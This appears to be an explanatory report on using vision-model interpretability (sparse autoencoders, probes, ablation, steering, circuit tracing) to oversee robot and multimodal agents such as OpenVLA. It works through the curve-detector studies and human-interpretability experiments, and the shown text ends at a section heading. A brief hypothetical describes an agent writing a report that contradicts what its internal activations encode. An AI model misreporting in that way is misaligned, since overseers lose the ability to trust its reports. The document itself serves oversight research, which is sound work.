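# What vision-model interpretability can tell us about overseeing multimodal and embodied agents

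## How an agent gets from camera to action, and what an overseer wants to know

Researchers in vision-model interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network gets from an image to an output by studying the numbers inside the network. The field developed around image classifiers, which only output a label such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Newer multimodal assistants answer questions about an image or click on parts of a screenshot, and robots use images to move an arm. Mistakes by systems that act can break things and injure people, so these systems need an overseer, such as a developer testing a model before release, an operator with a stop button, or a monitoring program. How much the work on classifiers can help an overseer depends on what happens to visual information after it leaves the camera.

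### From pixels to movement

Our example is a robot arm at a table with a bowl and a plate, given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". The arm runs OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced the model, and its code and weights are public. OpenVLA is a good model to follow because *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) writes out the model's computation with the size of every stage.

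The camera frame enters as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. A vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into lists of numbers called vectors, divides the frame into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches and produces one vector for each patch. OpenVLA has two encoders. SigLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and its 1,152 numbers per patch tend to capture what kind of thing is there. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and its 1,024 numbers per patch carry more spatial detail. OpenVLA joins the two vectors end to end, giving every patch 2,176 numbers.

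The language-model backbone (in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2) cannot use these vectors directly, because it represents each word as a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network called the projector converts each patch vector to that length. The 256 converted patches are then placed before the words of the instruction, and the backbone processes patches and words alike, as positions in one sequence, called tokens. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector at the word "bowl" can pick up information from the patches that show the bowl.

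Up to this point OpenVLA is an ordinary vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and produces text. A VLM's last layer assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats, producing sentences such as "The bowl is to the left of the plate." OpenVLA's developers kept this process but replaced the 256 least-used vocabulary entries with action tokens, which encode movement instead of text. Each movement has three components for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. For each component, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If the range for vertical movement were ten centimetres, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide. The model emits seven action tokens, a fixed routine converts them back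 into numbers, the arm moves a little, and the camera takes a new frame. OpenVLA receives only the current frame and keeps nothing from earlier ones.

Many later VLAs produce continuous numbers instead of action tokens, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) summarises. In *$\pi_0$*, an influential example from the company Physical Intelligence, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) attached an action expert to a 3-billion-parameter VLM. The expert is a separate network of 300 million parameters that turns the VLM's internal state into movements. It works on a chunk of 50 future actions at once, which is one second of motion at 50 commands a second. It generates the chunk by a method called flow matching, starting from random noise. The expert takes in the noisy chunk and the VLM's internal vectors for the images and the instruction, and outputs a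 direction in which to push every number in the chunk. The program moves the chunk a tenth of the way in that direction and feeds it back in, and after ten rounds the chunk is a usable stretch of movement. To train the expert, the developers mix demonstrated chunks with varying amounts of noise and teach the network the direction from the noise to the demonstration.

Information in this design runs one way. The program runs the backbone once, stores the result, and lets the expert consult it in all ten rounds, so the backbone's vectors take shape before any movement exists. (*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers* proposes a model in which the VLM also reads the half-finished movement.)

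The successor model adds words. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, have one network write a short subtask and then produce the movements for it:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is the observation (camera images plus the robot's own joint readings), $\ell$ is the overall instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ is the written subtask and $a$ is the chunk of actions. For the instruction about the plate, $\hat{\ell}$ might be "pick up the bowl". Reading the subtask helps an overseer, but the movement also depends on $o$, so the overseer can't tell from the text alone which object in the picture the arm is heading for. The model also writes subtasks less often than it produces movements, and some versions write none. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), for example, fine-tuned the public release of the model without subtask text.

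### Three kinds of agent

When a VLM answers in words, a person can check the answer against the image. Many VLAs give no such answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the fact sheet for a current VLA, lists text, images and joint readings as inputs, and numerical robot actions as the only output. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, observes that current safety practice relies on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. A VLA that outputs only joint commands has no such text to monitor. VLAs are also still advancing, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented Google DeepMind's latest one in November.

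General-purpose VLMs have also started to control machines through tools. On a computer, such an agent receives screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes the same arrangement with a robot in place of the computer. The tools differ in how directly they control the motors. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models set motor torques, wrote controller programs, or gave high-level commands to an already trained robot policy (a rule, usually a network, that maps observations to actions). Google sells a VLM for high-level control, which plans a task in steps and hands the motor work to a VLA (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

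In the bowl example, a planning VLM might write "the bowl is left of the plate" and call the arm's VLA with the instruction "pick up the bowl". The VLM produces the sentences and the VLA produces the movements. Although both process the same scene, there is no guarantee that they identified the same bowl.

### What an overseer wants to know

Developers mostly train VLAs by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the recorded actions, given the recorded images and instruction. Suppose the task is to pick up a bowl, and the bowl starts at the same spot in every demonstration. One policy could find the bowl in the image and reach for it, while another could reach for that spot regardless of what is there. Both would reproduce every demonstration and get the same training score, and a person watching them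 at that table would see the same movements. But if someone moved the bowl ten centimetres to the right, the second policy would miss it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests whether real robot policies follow the instruction or replay a path to a remembered location.

An overseer should test this suspicion by moving the bowl, which takes less work than looking inside the network. But the tester has to suspect the right thing beforehand. The policy might depend on the tablecloth, the shadow of the arm, or a sticker that every training bowl happened to carry, and no test programme covers all such combinations. Video of a failure also may not show its cause. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Either the policy had the bowl's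 position wrong or it started closing the gripper too early. The two errors look identical from outside, and they probably call for different repairs.

So there are things an overseer would like to learn from the network itself, and most of them come down to three questions.

*Is the agent relying on the right cue?* A spurious cue, such as the fixed spot on the table, is a property that predicted the right answer in training but is not what the task is about.

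An overseer wants to know whether an agent's report matches what the agent registered. Suppose an agent writes "the plate is empty" when a bowl is on it. This is a perceptual error if the network's internal vectors don't encode the bowl, and a misreport if they do. A better camera might fix the perceptual error, but it would not fix the misreport.

An overseer also wants to know the agent's goal, which its movements may not reveal at first. An arm reaching for a bowl looks the same for the first second whether it will put the bowl on the plate or in the sink. Levine argues that an agent's safety depends on both its goals and its beliefs. A drone that delivers pizza could carry a bomb if given a different goal. Even with a harmless goal, it could set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address. An overseer who knows the goal therefore still needs to know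 what the agent registered.

### Features, and why they overlap

An overseer with access to the weights can record everything between the camera and the motors as activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer produces for a given input. In OpenVLA, each layer of the backbone produces more than a million numbers per frame for the image patches alone, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

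Researchers look for features instead of reading each number on its own. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to one recognisable property, such as a curve or a closed gripper. To measure how strongly it is present, they take the dot product of the activation with the direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out this picture and explained that single numbers are hard to read because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it works when few features are present at once.

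The smallest case is a layer with two numbers and three properties to represent. Let "gripper near the bowl" have the direction (1, 0), "arm moving down" (0, 1), and "gripper about to close" (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, but three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions. When only "about to close" is present, the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with "near the bowl" is 0.6, although the gripper is nowhere near the bowl. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps can be much smaller, but they do not vanish. Representing each property by a single direction also has limits. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape.

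### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network whose job is to untangle the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers, the encoder computes a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

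$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The loss requires no labels. Its left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. Its right-hand term adds up the entries of the code, so every active feature increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

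With the three toy directions as the dictionary and $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero, two codes perfectly reconstruct the earlier activation (0.6, 0.8). The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) means "fairly near the bowl and moving down", and (0, 0, 1) means "about to close". With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.14 for the two-feature code and 0.10 for the one-feature code, so training favours the one-feature code. An encoder can find this code by taking the three dot products (0.6, 0.8, 1), multiplying each by 5 and subtracting 4. This gives (−1, 0, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0, 1). The same encoder also returns the correct code when either of the other two features appears alone at strength 1.

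The price on active features has a side effect. Lowering the last entry from 1 to 0.95 spoils the reconstruction slightly but saves more on the penalty, so the cheapest code understates the feature. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

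The researcher now chooses the number of active features directly, and $\lambda$ disappears.

Neither variant guarantees the right features. Suppose the gripper is near the bowl and the arm is moving down, so the activation is (1, 1). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.4. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ that uses those dot products keeps only the 1.4 and rebuilds (0.84, 1.12). The squared error is 0.04 on an activation of squared length 2, or 2%, yet an overseer would see "about to close" when the network had not encoded that. A larger $k$ makes this kind of misreading less likely, but a low reconstruction error alone never rules it out.

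### Finding out what the network uses

When the overseer already has a property in mind, a linear probe is simpler. The overseer records activations from frames in which the gripper holds the bowl and frames in which it does not, then fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. For a quantity such as the bowl's position, the overseer fits a linear regression instead. If the probe works on new frames, the property is decodable from the activations.

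A property can be decodable from a model's activations without affecting what the model does. Consider the policy that always reaches for the same spot. Its vision encoder came from a model trained on huge numbers of ordinary pictures, so the bowl's true position may well be decodable from its activations in every frame, even though the arm ignores it. A probe could therefore give the same reassuring result for this policy and for one that follows the bowl. The two policies differ in whether the property is *used*, meaning that changing it changes what the model does, and testing that requires intervening on the model.

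Ablation means removing something, such as a feature or a whole layer's contribution, and seeing what breaks. Because of superposition, removing one feature can damage another. For example, the toy activation (1, 0) contains only "near the bowl". Deleting the "about to close" direction from it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which lowers the "near the bowl" reading from 1 to 0.64.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test how they affect its behaviour. Grant and colleagues extend it to whole rollouts (complete attempts at a task) and call this injection. For example, a researcher could record the activations while a robot arm fetches a bowl from the left, then write them into the network step by step while the bowl is on the right. If the arm goes left, the copied activations encoded the destination.

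Steering changes a feature or direction while the model runs. Clamping the "about to close" feature at a high value should make the gripper close early, if the label is right and the policy acts through that feature. Levine calls steering "often brittle and unreliable", and a hard enough push in any direction can disturb a network, so Ahmed and colleagues compare each clamped feature with random ones pushed equally hard. Interventions also help test whether an agent has a goal representation, which is a set of activations that encodes what the agent is trying to reach and redirects the agent when somebody changes it. A probe can establish only the encoding, so testing whether the activations redirect the agent requires changing them.

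All of these methods can be applied to a single feature without showing what produces it. To find that out, researchers trace circuits. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights between them, that together compute something. In the policy that finds the bowl, the connections into "about to close" should come from features for the bowl and the gripper. In the policy that replays a location, they would come from the arm's joint readings and not from features for the bowl.

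## Features and circuits found inside image models

Researchers worked out many of these methods on image classifiers. The best-known early results come from InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. It is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformers inside OpenVLA. Each of its units, called neurons, has a small grid of weights that slides across the image, so the neuron produces one number for every position:

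$$a_j(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\delta} W_{ij}(\delta)\, a_i(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $a_j(p)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at position $p$, $b_j$ is a learned offset, $i$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, and $\delta$ runs over the cells of the grid. $W_{ij}(\delta)$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ at that cell. A neuron fires when the sum inside the ReLU is positive. A single neuron is the simplest direction in a layer's activations, so researchers began by looking for features in individual neurons.

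### What makes a neuron fire

Researchers can misjudge what a neuron detects if they only look at the photographs that excite it most. Many of the photographs that most excite one InceptionV1 neuron show clocks, but Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that the neuron responds to curves.

Feature visualisation avoids this problem by building an image from scratch. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The procedure searches for

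$$x^* = \arg\max_x \;\big[a_j(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $R$ is a regulariser, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the search tends to end in fine speckle that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. A typical $R$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Many researchers also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, which removes patterns that work only at one exact position.

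Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the image as causal evidence in *Zoom In*, which a collection of photographs cannot provide. But the image shows only what activates the neuron most, so if a neuron responds strongly to two patterns, the image may show just one. To check for this, Cammarata and colleagues generated several images at once, optimizing them to differ from one another as well as to activate the neuron. For the neurons they studied, every image still showed curves.

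Looking at pictures neuron by neuron is slow. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, attaches labels automatically. It uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and materials. For each neuron, the method marks the area $M$ where the activation is unusually high and compares it with the area $L$ that people outlined for a concept, across the whole dataset:

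$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Suppose a neuron's marked area covers 900 pixels, the outlined bowls cover 1,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 1,300 pixels, so the score is 600 divided by 1,300, or 0.46. The neuron gets the label of its best-scoring concept if that score is above a minimum. The method can only find concepts that somebody outlined, and a high overlap doesn't show that the network uses the neuron.

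### The curve detectors

*Zoom In* proposed a more ambitious programme of explaining the weights as well as the neurons. It made three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

The most thorough case from Cammarata and colleagues is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover most orientations. The team visualised the neurons, and Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations of the neuron under study. Strong activations nearly always occurred on images with curves in the expected orientation. When the team rotated an image, one neuron's activation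 fell as the next neuron's rose. Drawn curves, with no objects in the image, pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. The hand-sorted neuron fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak cases did not look like curves. *Curve Detectors* weights each case by activation strength and attributes 55% of the total to curves and imperfect curves. It attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some of the supposed errors did turn out to contain faint curves. A high activation is therefore good evidence of a curve, but a low positive activation is poor evidence. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

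The circuit behind these neurons starts with filters for edges, the boundaries between light and dark. Over the next layers the network combines edges into short lines, then into longer lines and small curves, and then into the full curve detectors. Each connection in the last step is a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The weights from small-curve detectors of a similar orientation are positive along the shape of the curve, and those from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative there.

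For example, suppose five cells lie along the path, with weight +1 from matching detectors and −1 from opposing ones, and the offset is −3. A full curve activates the matching detectors in all five cells, so the sum is 5 − 3 = 2 and the neuron fires. A straight line might activate them in two cells, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. A curve bent the other way activates the opposing detectors in all five cells, which gives −5 − 3 = −8, and ReLU turns that into 0 too.

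In the strongest test of this account, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the circuit by hand, setting about 50,000 weights according to the algorithm the team had worked out instead of copying the trained values. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, so the algorithm is enough to detect curves. The handmade version handled colours and textures less well, so the trained weights also do something the account leaves out.

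### The car detector

A neuron in a middle layer responds to cars and takes input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window detectors are positive in the upper part of the grid of weights, and those from the wheel detectors are positive in the lower part, so the neuron fires most when windows sit above wheels. An overseer would want this kind of explanation because it identifies the cues and their arrangement. It also predicts that an upside-down car should excite the neuron less.

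There is less evidence for the car detector than for curves. It consists of the weights and pictures showing what each neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, but they report no such edit for the car detector.

In the next layer, the network spreads the clean car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This was an early observed case of superposition. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can then distinguish which of the two a neuron's activity represents.

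How much of this applies to a robot depends on whether different models learn similar features. If they do, researchers could catalogue visual features once and look for them in any encoder. *Zoom In* found curve detectors in four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called its evidence anecdotal. Studying the curve family also took the team months instead of the week they expected, and its ten neurons are a small part of a network. To reverse-engineer a whole network, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, researchers must correctly understand all its neurons and then understand the weights that connect them.

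### Neurons for people and ideas

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images with captions instead of category labels. It has one network for images and one for text, and training brought the vector for each image close to the vector for its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied the image network with feature visualisation and dataset examples. They found neurons that respond to the same person or idea in very different forms. One fires for photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and for the word "spider" written in an image. Another responds to written thanks in English, French, German and Spanish.

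CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to both a photograph of the masked character and the written word "spider", which share almost nothing at the level of pixels, whereas a curve detector's inputs all share a shape. CLIP's neurons also group things by association. The Spider-Man neuron responds to other heroes and villains from the comics, a neuron for immigration responds to Latin America, and one for terrorism responds to the Middle East. A developer choosing an encoder for a security robot would want to know about the terrorism neuron. Because CLIP responds to writing, a written word can also mislead it about the object the word is attached to.

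OpenVLA's SigLIP encoder also learned from captions, so it may well contain similar neurons, though someone would have to check. Even a long list of neurons may leave out things the model can do. CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but Goh and colleagues found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a computation resembling "California" plus "city".

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

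A feature may have no neuron of its own, which is one reason to search for features in other directions in activation space. Another is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret because if a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

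*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several methods for labelling individual neurons that ran into this obstacle. The problem seems to be worse in later layers, which encode objects and scenes. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, took the images that most strongly activate each neuron of ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, and measured whether they fall into separate groups with different meanings. Later layers scored substantially higher than early ones.

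Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that Cammarata, who led the work on curves, has since argued that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern, which people may simply lack a word for. For the cat-and-car neuron, at least, *Zoom In* looked for a shared pattern and did not find one. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

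Most recent work avoids the question by training SAEs, whose features can point in any direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that most vision SAEs are trained on a single vector for the whole image. Training on the vectors of individual patches instead gives each feature a value at every patch. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, using patches from CLIP's image encoder and from DINOv2, the OpenVLA encoder trained without captions. Both are vision transformers, which use attention as OpenVLA's backbone does. Each SAE had 24,576 features.

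One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. The researchers then searched the DINOv2 features for counterparts. The closest match for "Brazil" responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. The researchers concluded that learning from captions gives a model cultural knowledge that it does not get from pictures alone.

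The evidence that CLIP has a Brazil feature is stronger than the evidence that DINOv2 lacks one. An SAE has a limited dictionary, and another SAE trained on the same DINOv2 activations might have found a Brazil direction. Still, the comparison suggests that in a robot with both kinds of encoder, features for abstract categories are more likely to turn up in the encoder trained on captions.

### Changing a feature

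Stevens and colleagues also wanted to know whether their features affect what a model does. They encode an activation $x$ into a code $f$, change one entry of the code, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place. Written out, most of this cancels. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction before the edit and $\hat{x}'$ the one after it, then

$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

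where $d_i$ is the dictionary direction of feature $i$. The edit moves the activation along one direction and leaves everything else in place, so errors in the reconstruction cannot pass for effects of the feature.

Editing features for a bird's markings in this way could change the species that a classifier reported. In a system that labels every part of a scene, suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed that material's label and preserved the others. The features were decodable, and these results show that at least the small output networks attached to the encoder used them.

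*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for aircraft photographs. Sharma trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on that stage and picked eight whose strongest examples looked meaningful, such as the passenger windows of airliners and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most strongly and tested two interventions, blurring part of the photograph and setting the feature to zero inside the network.

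| Intervention | Predictions that changed | Drop in the correct family's score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch | 1.5% | 0.478 |
| Blur the 3-by-3 block around it | 22.0% | 4.503 |
| Blur a random 3-by-3 block | 4.5% | 1.074 |
| Set the feature to zero at that patch | 0% | 0.007 |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0% | 0.098 |

The features located parts of the image that matter to the prediction, since blurring those parts changed it about five times as often as blurring random ones. But removing any single feature changed no predictions. Blurring is the more severe intervention because it removes the detail behind every feature in the blurred area, while removing one feature leaves thousands in place. Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many features and positions.

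The classifier's design probably contributes to the difference from the earlier study. ConvNeXt averages all 49 positions before predicting a family, which dilutes the effect of an edit at one position 49-fold. A system that labels each patch from that patch's own vector doesn't dilute the edit this way. So if an overseer zeroes one feature in a robot policy and sees no change, the policy may still use the property that the feature represents.

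Zhang and colleagues tested whether groups of features in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, match a category better than single features do. They scored each group by F1, which is 1 when the group is active on every photograph of the category and on no others. For the tench, a fish, one feature of a ReLU SAE scored 0.446, and requiring five features to be active together raised the score to 0.768. Across ten image categories and five text categories, 13 of the 15 did best with several features when the SAE used ReLU. But for 12 of the 15, a single feature of a TopK SAE gave the best score overall. The number of features an overseer has to watch therefore depends partly on the kind of SAE used.

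Feature names also call for caution. Sharma's landing-gear feature sometimes fires on engines, and all 50 of its strongest examples show the Boeing 737. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of such features' interpretability conflict with one another. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied SAEs beyond image-only models, to an image generator and to LLaVA, a vision-language model.

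### From single photographs to a moving arm

The aircraft classifier labels a single photograph and takes no instructions, so every feature inside it depends on the image alone. The robot arm at the table can receive "put the bowl on the plate" or "put the bowl in the sink" with exactly the same camera frame. OpenVLA's vision encoders run before the instruction enters the computation, so their features have the same values in both cases. An overseer could use an SAE trained on those encoders to check whether they detected the bowl, but the difference between the two tasks must arise later in the model.

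The photographs shown to a classifier also come in no particular order. But for a robot model, checking a label such as "gripper about to close" requires knowing what happened next, so researchers need recordings of whole rollouts. This is true even for OpenVLA, which keeps nothing from earlier frames, because the label refers to a later event.

The arm's movements also change what the camera records. Sharma could edit a feature and count changed labels because the classifier's output didn't affect the next photograph. If an edit makes the arm drift by a millimetre, the policy chooses its next action from a slightly different frame. It may correct the drift, or the drift may grow until the frames no longer resemble any demonstration. An edit that barely changes one movement could therefore ruin the task or make no difference to it, and measuring the edit's effect on a single frame won't show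 which.

Finally, a classifier's only task is to label the image, while a policy may encode a bowl both as an object on the table and as the thing to fetch. If there are two bowls, a feature that responds to pictures of bowls would be active for both, and the overseer would still not know which one the arm will pick up.

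## How to test whether a feature means what its label says

A feature's label usually starts as a guess. Someone looks at the images that activate the feature most, sees a stop sign in all of them, and writes "stop sign present". The overseer of a self-driving car might rely on that label to check whether the car detected a sign before driving through a junction. The overseer can use four tests, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, to judge how far to trust the label.

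### Four tests for one label

In the *decoding test*, the overseer checks whether the feature separates frames with a stop sign from frames without one. Suppose 100 frames out of 1,000 show a sign, and the feature is active in 90 of them and in 60 of the others. The F1 score combines the 90 hits, the 60 false alarms and the 10 misses:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 90}{2 \times 90 + 60 + 10} = 0.72$$

A good score means that the property is decodable, but the car may still ignore it.

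In the *intervention test*, the overseer changes the feature in a simulator and watches the car. If the label "stop sign present" is right, clamping the feature high on an empty road should make the car brake, and setting it to zero in front of a stop sign should make the car drive on. The feature fails if the car swerves, or if it brakes just as hard when the overseer clamps a random feature. Sharma's aircraft features failed this test individually, since removing any one of them changed no predictions. Passing still leaves some doubt about the label. If the feature responds to any red object beside the road, and the car brakes for red objects, clamping the feature will make the car brake just as it would if the label were right.

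The *new-scenes test* uses scenes for which the label and its rivals predict different activations. If "stop sign" is the right label, the feature should stay inactive for a red balloon on a post but activate for a stop sign at night or half hidden by a branch. Digitally erasing the sign from a picture of a junction should switch the feature off.

In the *baseline test*, the overseer repeats the measurements with simpler methods. If random directions also reach an F1 of 0.70, the original 0.72 is poor evidence for the label. If a linear probe trained on a few hundred labelled frames reaches 0.95, an overseer who only cares about stop signs should use the probe.

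### Can people predict what a feature responds to?

A label also has to help the person who reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula for the usefulness of an explanation, based on how often people correctly predict what the model will do:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) first ran this kind of experiment, on the hidden layers of InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people images that activate a neuron very strongly and very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. In the main comparison, ten people were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images from feature visualisation, and 92% of the time when they were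 ordinary photographs. Without examples, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the utility was about 0.32 for synthetic images and 0.42 for photographs. A further experiment with 23 people gave the same result, and experts did no better than laypeople.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with nine models, 767 neurons and more than 130,000 responses. Participants scored around 80% with photographs, whichever model the neurons came from. They scored slightly lower on neurons from the newest designs tested, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on those from InceptionV1, which dates from 2014. Pre-training on 400 million images instead of one million did not raise scores.

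The task behind these scores was easy because the two photographs were among the strongest and weakest activators in the whole dataset. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested photographs from the 99th percentile of activations, which is still very high. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. This harder version is closer to what an overseer would face, since a rainy road is unlikely to produce one of a stop-sign feature's strongest activations.

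Both studies are now dated, because they tested single neurons and because *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the task itself. When the strongly activating examples were replaced with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron, participants should have scored 50%, the chance level. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could rule out photographs that resembled the weakly activating examples. The 2023 study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer's score is higher, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

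Colin and colleagues therefore removed the choice between two photographs. Participants studied the images that most strongly activated an SAE feature, with heatmaps showing where it fired, and clicked where they expected it to fire in a new photograph. In a second task, they described the feature in words. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | What it learned from | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
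|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The older finding that better models are not easier to interpret still holds with the new method. None of the four general-purpose encoders scored higher than ViT-B, a plain classifier of the same size, and performance on other vision tasks did not predict the click scores. OpenVLA combines the two lowest-scoring encoders, although in larger versions than the study tested.

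DINOv2 has the lowest click score but the highest confidence, so people can feel that they understand a feature when they don't. This is a problem for studies that only ask people whether a feature is interpretable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at visualisations and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" for each feature.

Training encoders to have features that fire in small, confined regions may make them easier for people to understand. Models with such features had higher click scores (a rank correlation of 0.91, though across only six models). DINOv3's training explicitly encourages them, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. But oversight requires more than predicting where a feature fires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also defines a debugging utility, which measures whether an explanation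 helps people find and repair a model's errors, and none of these three experiments measured that.

### Synthetic images and saliency maps

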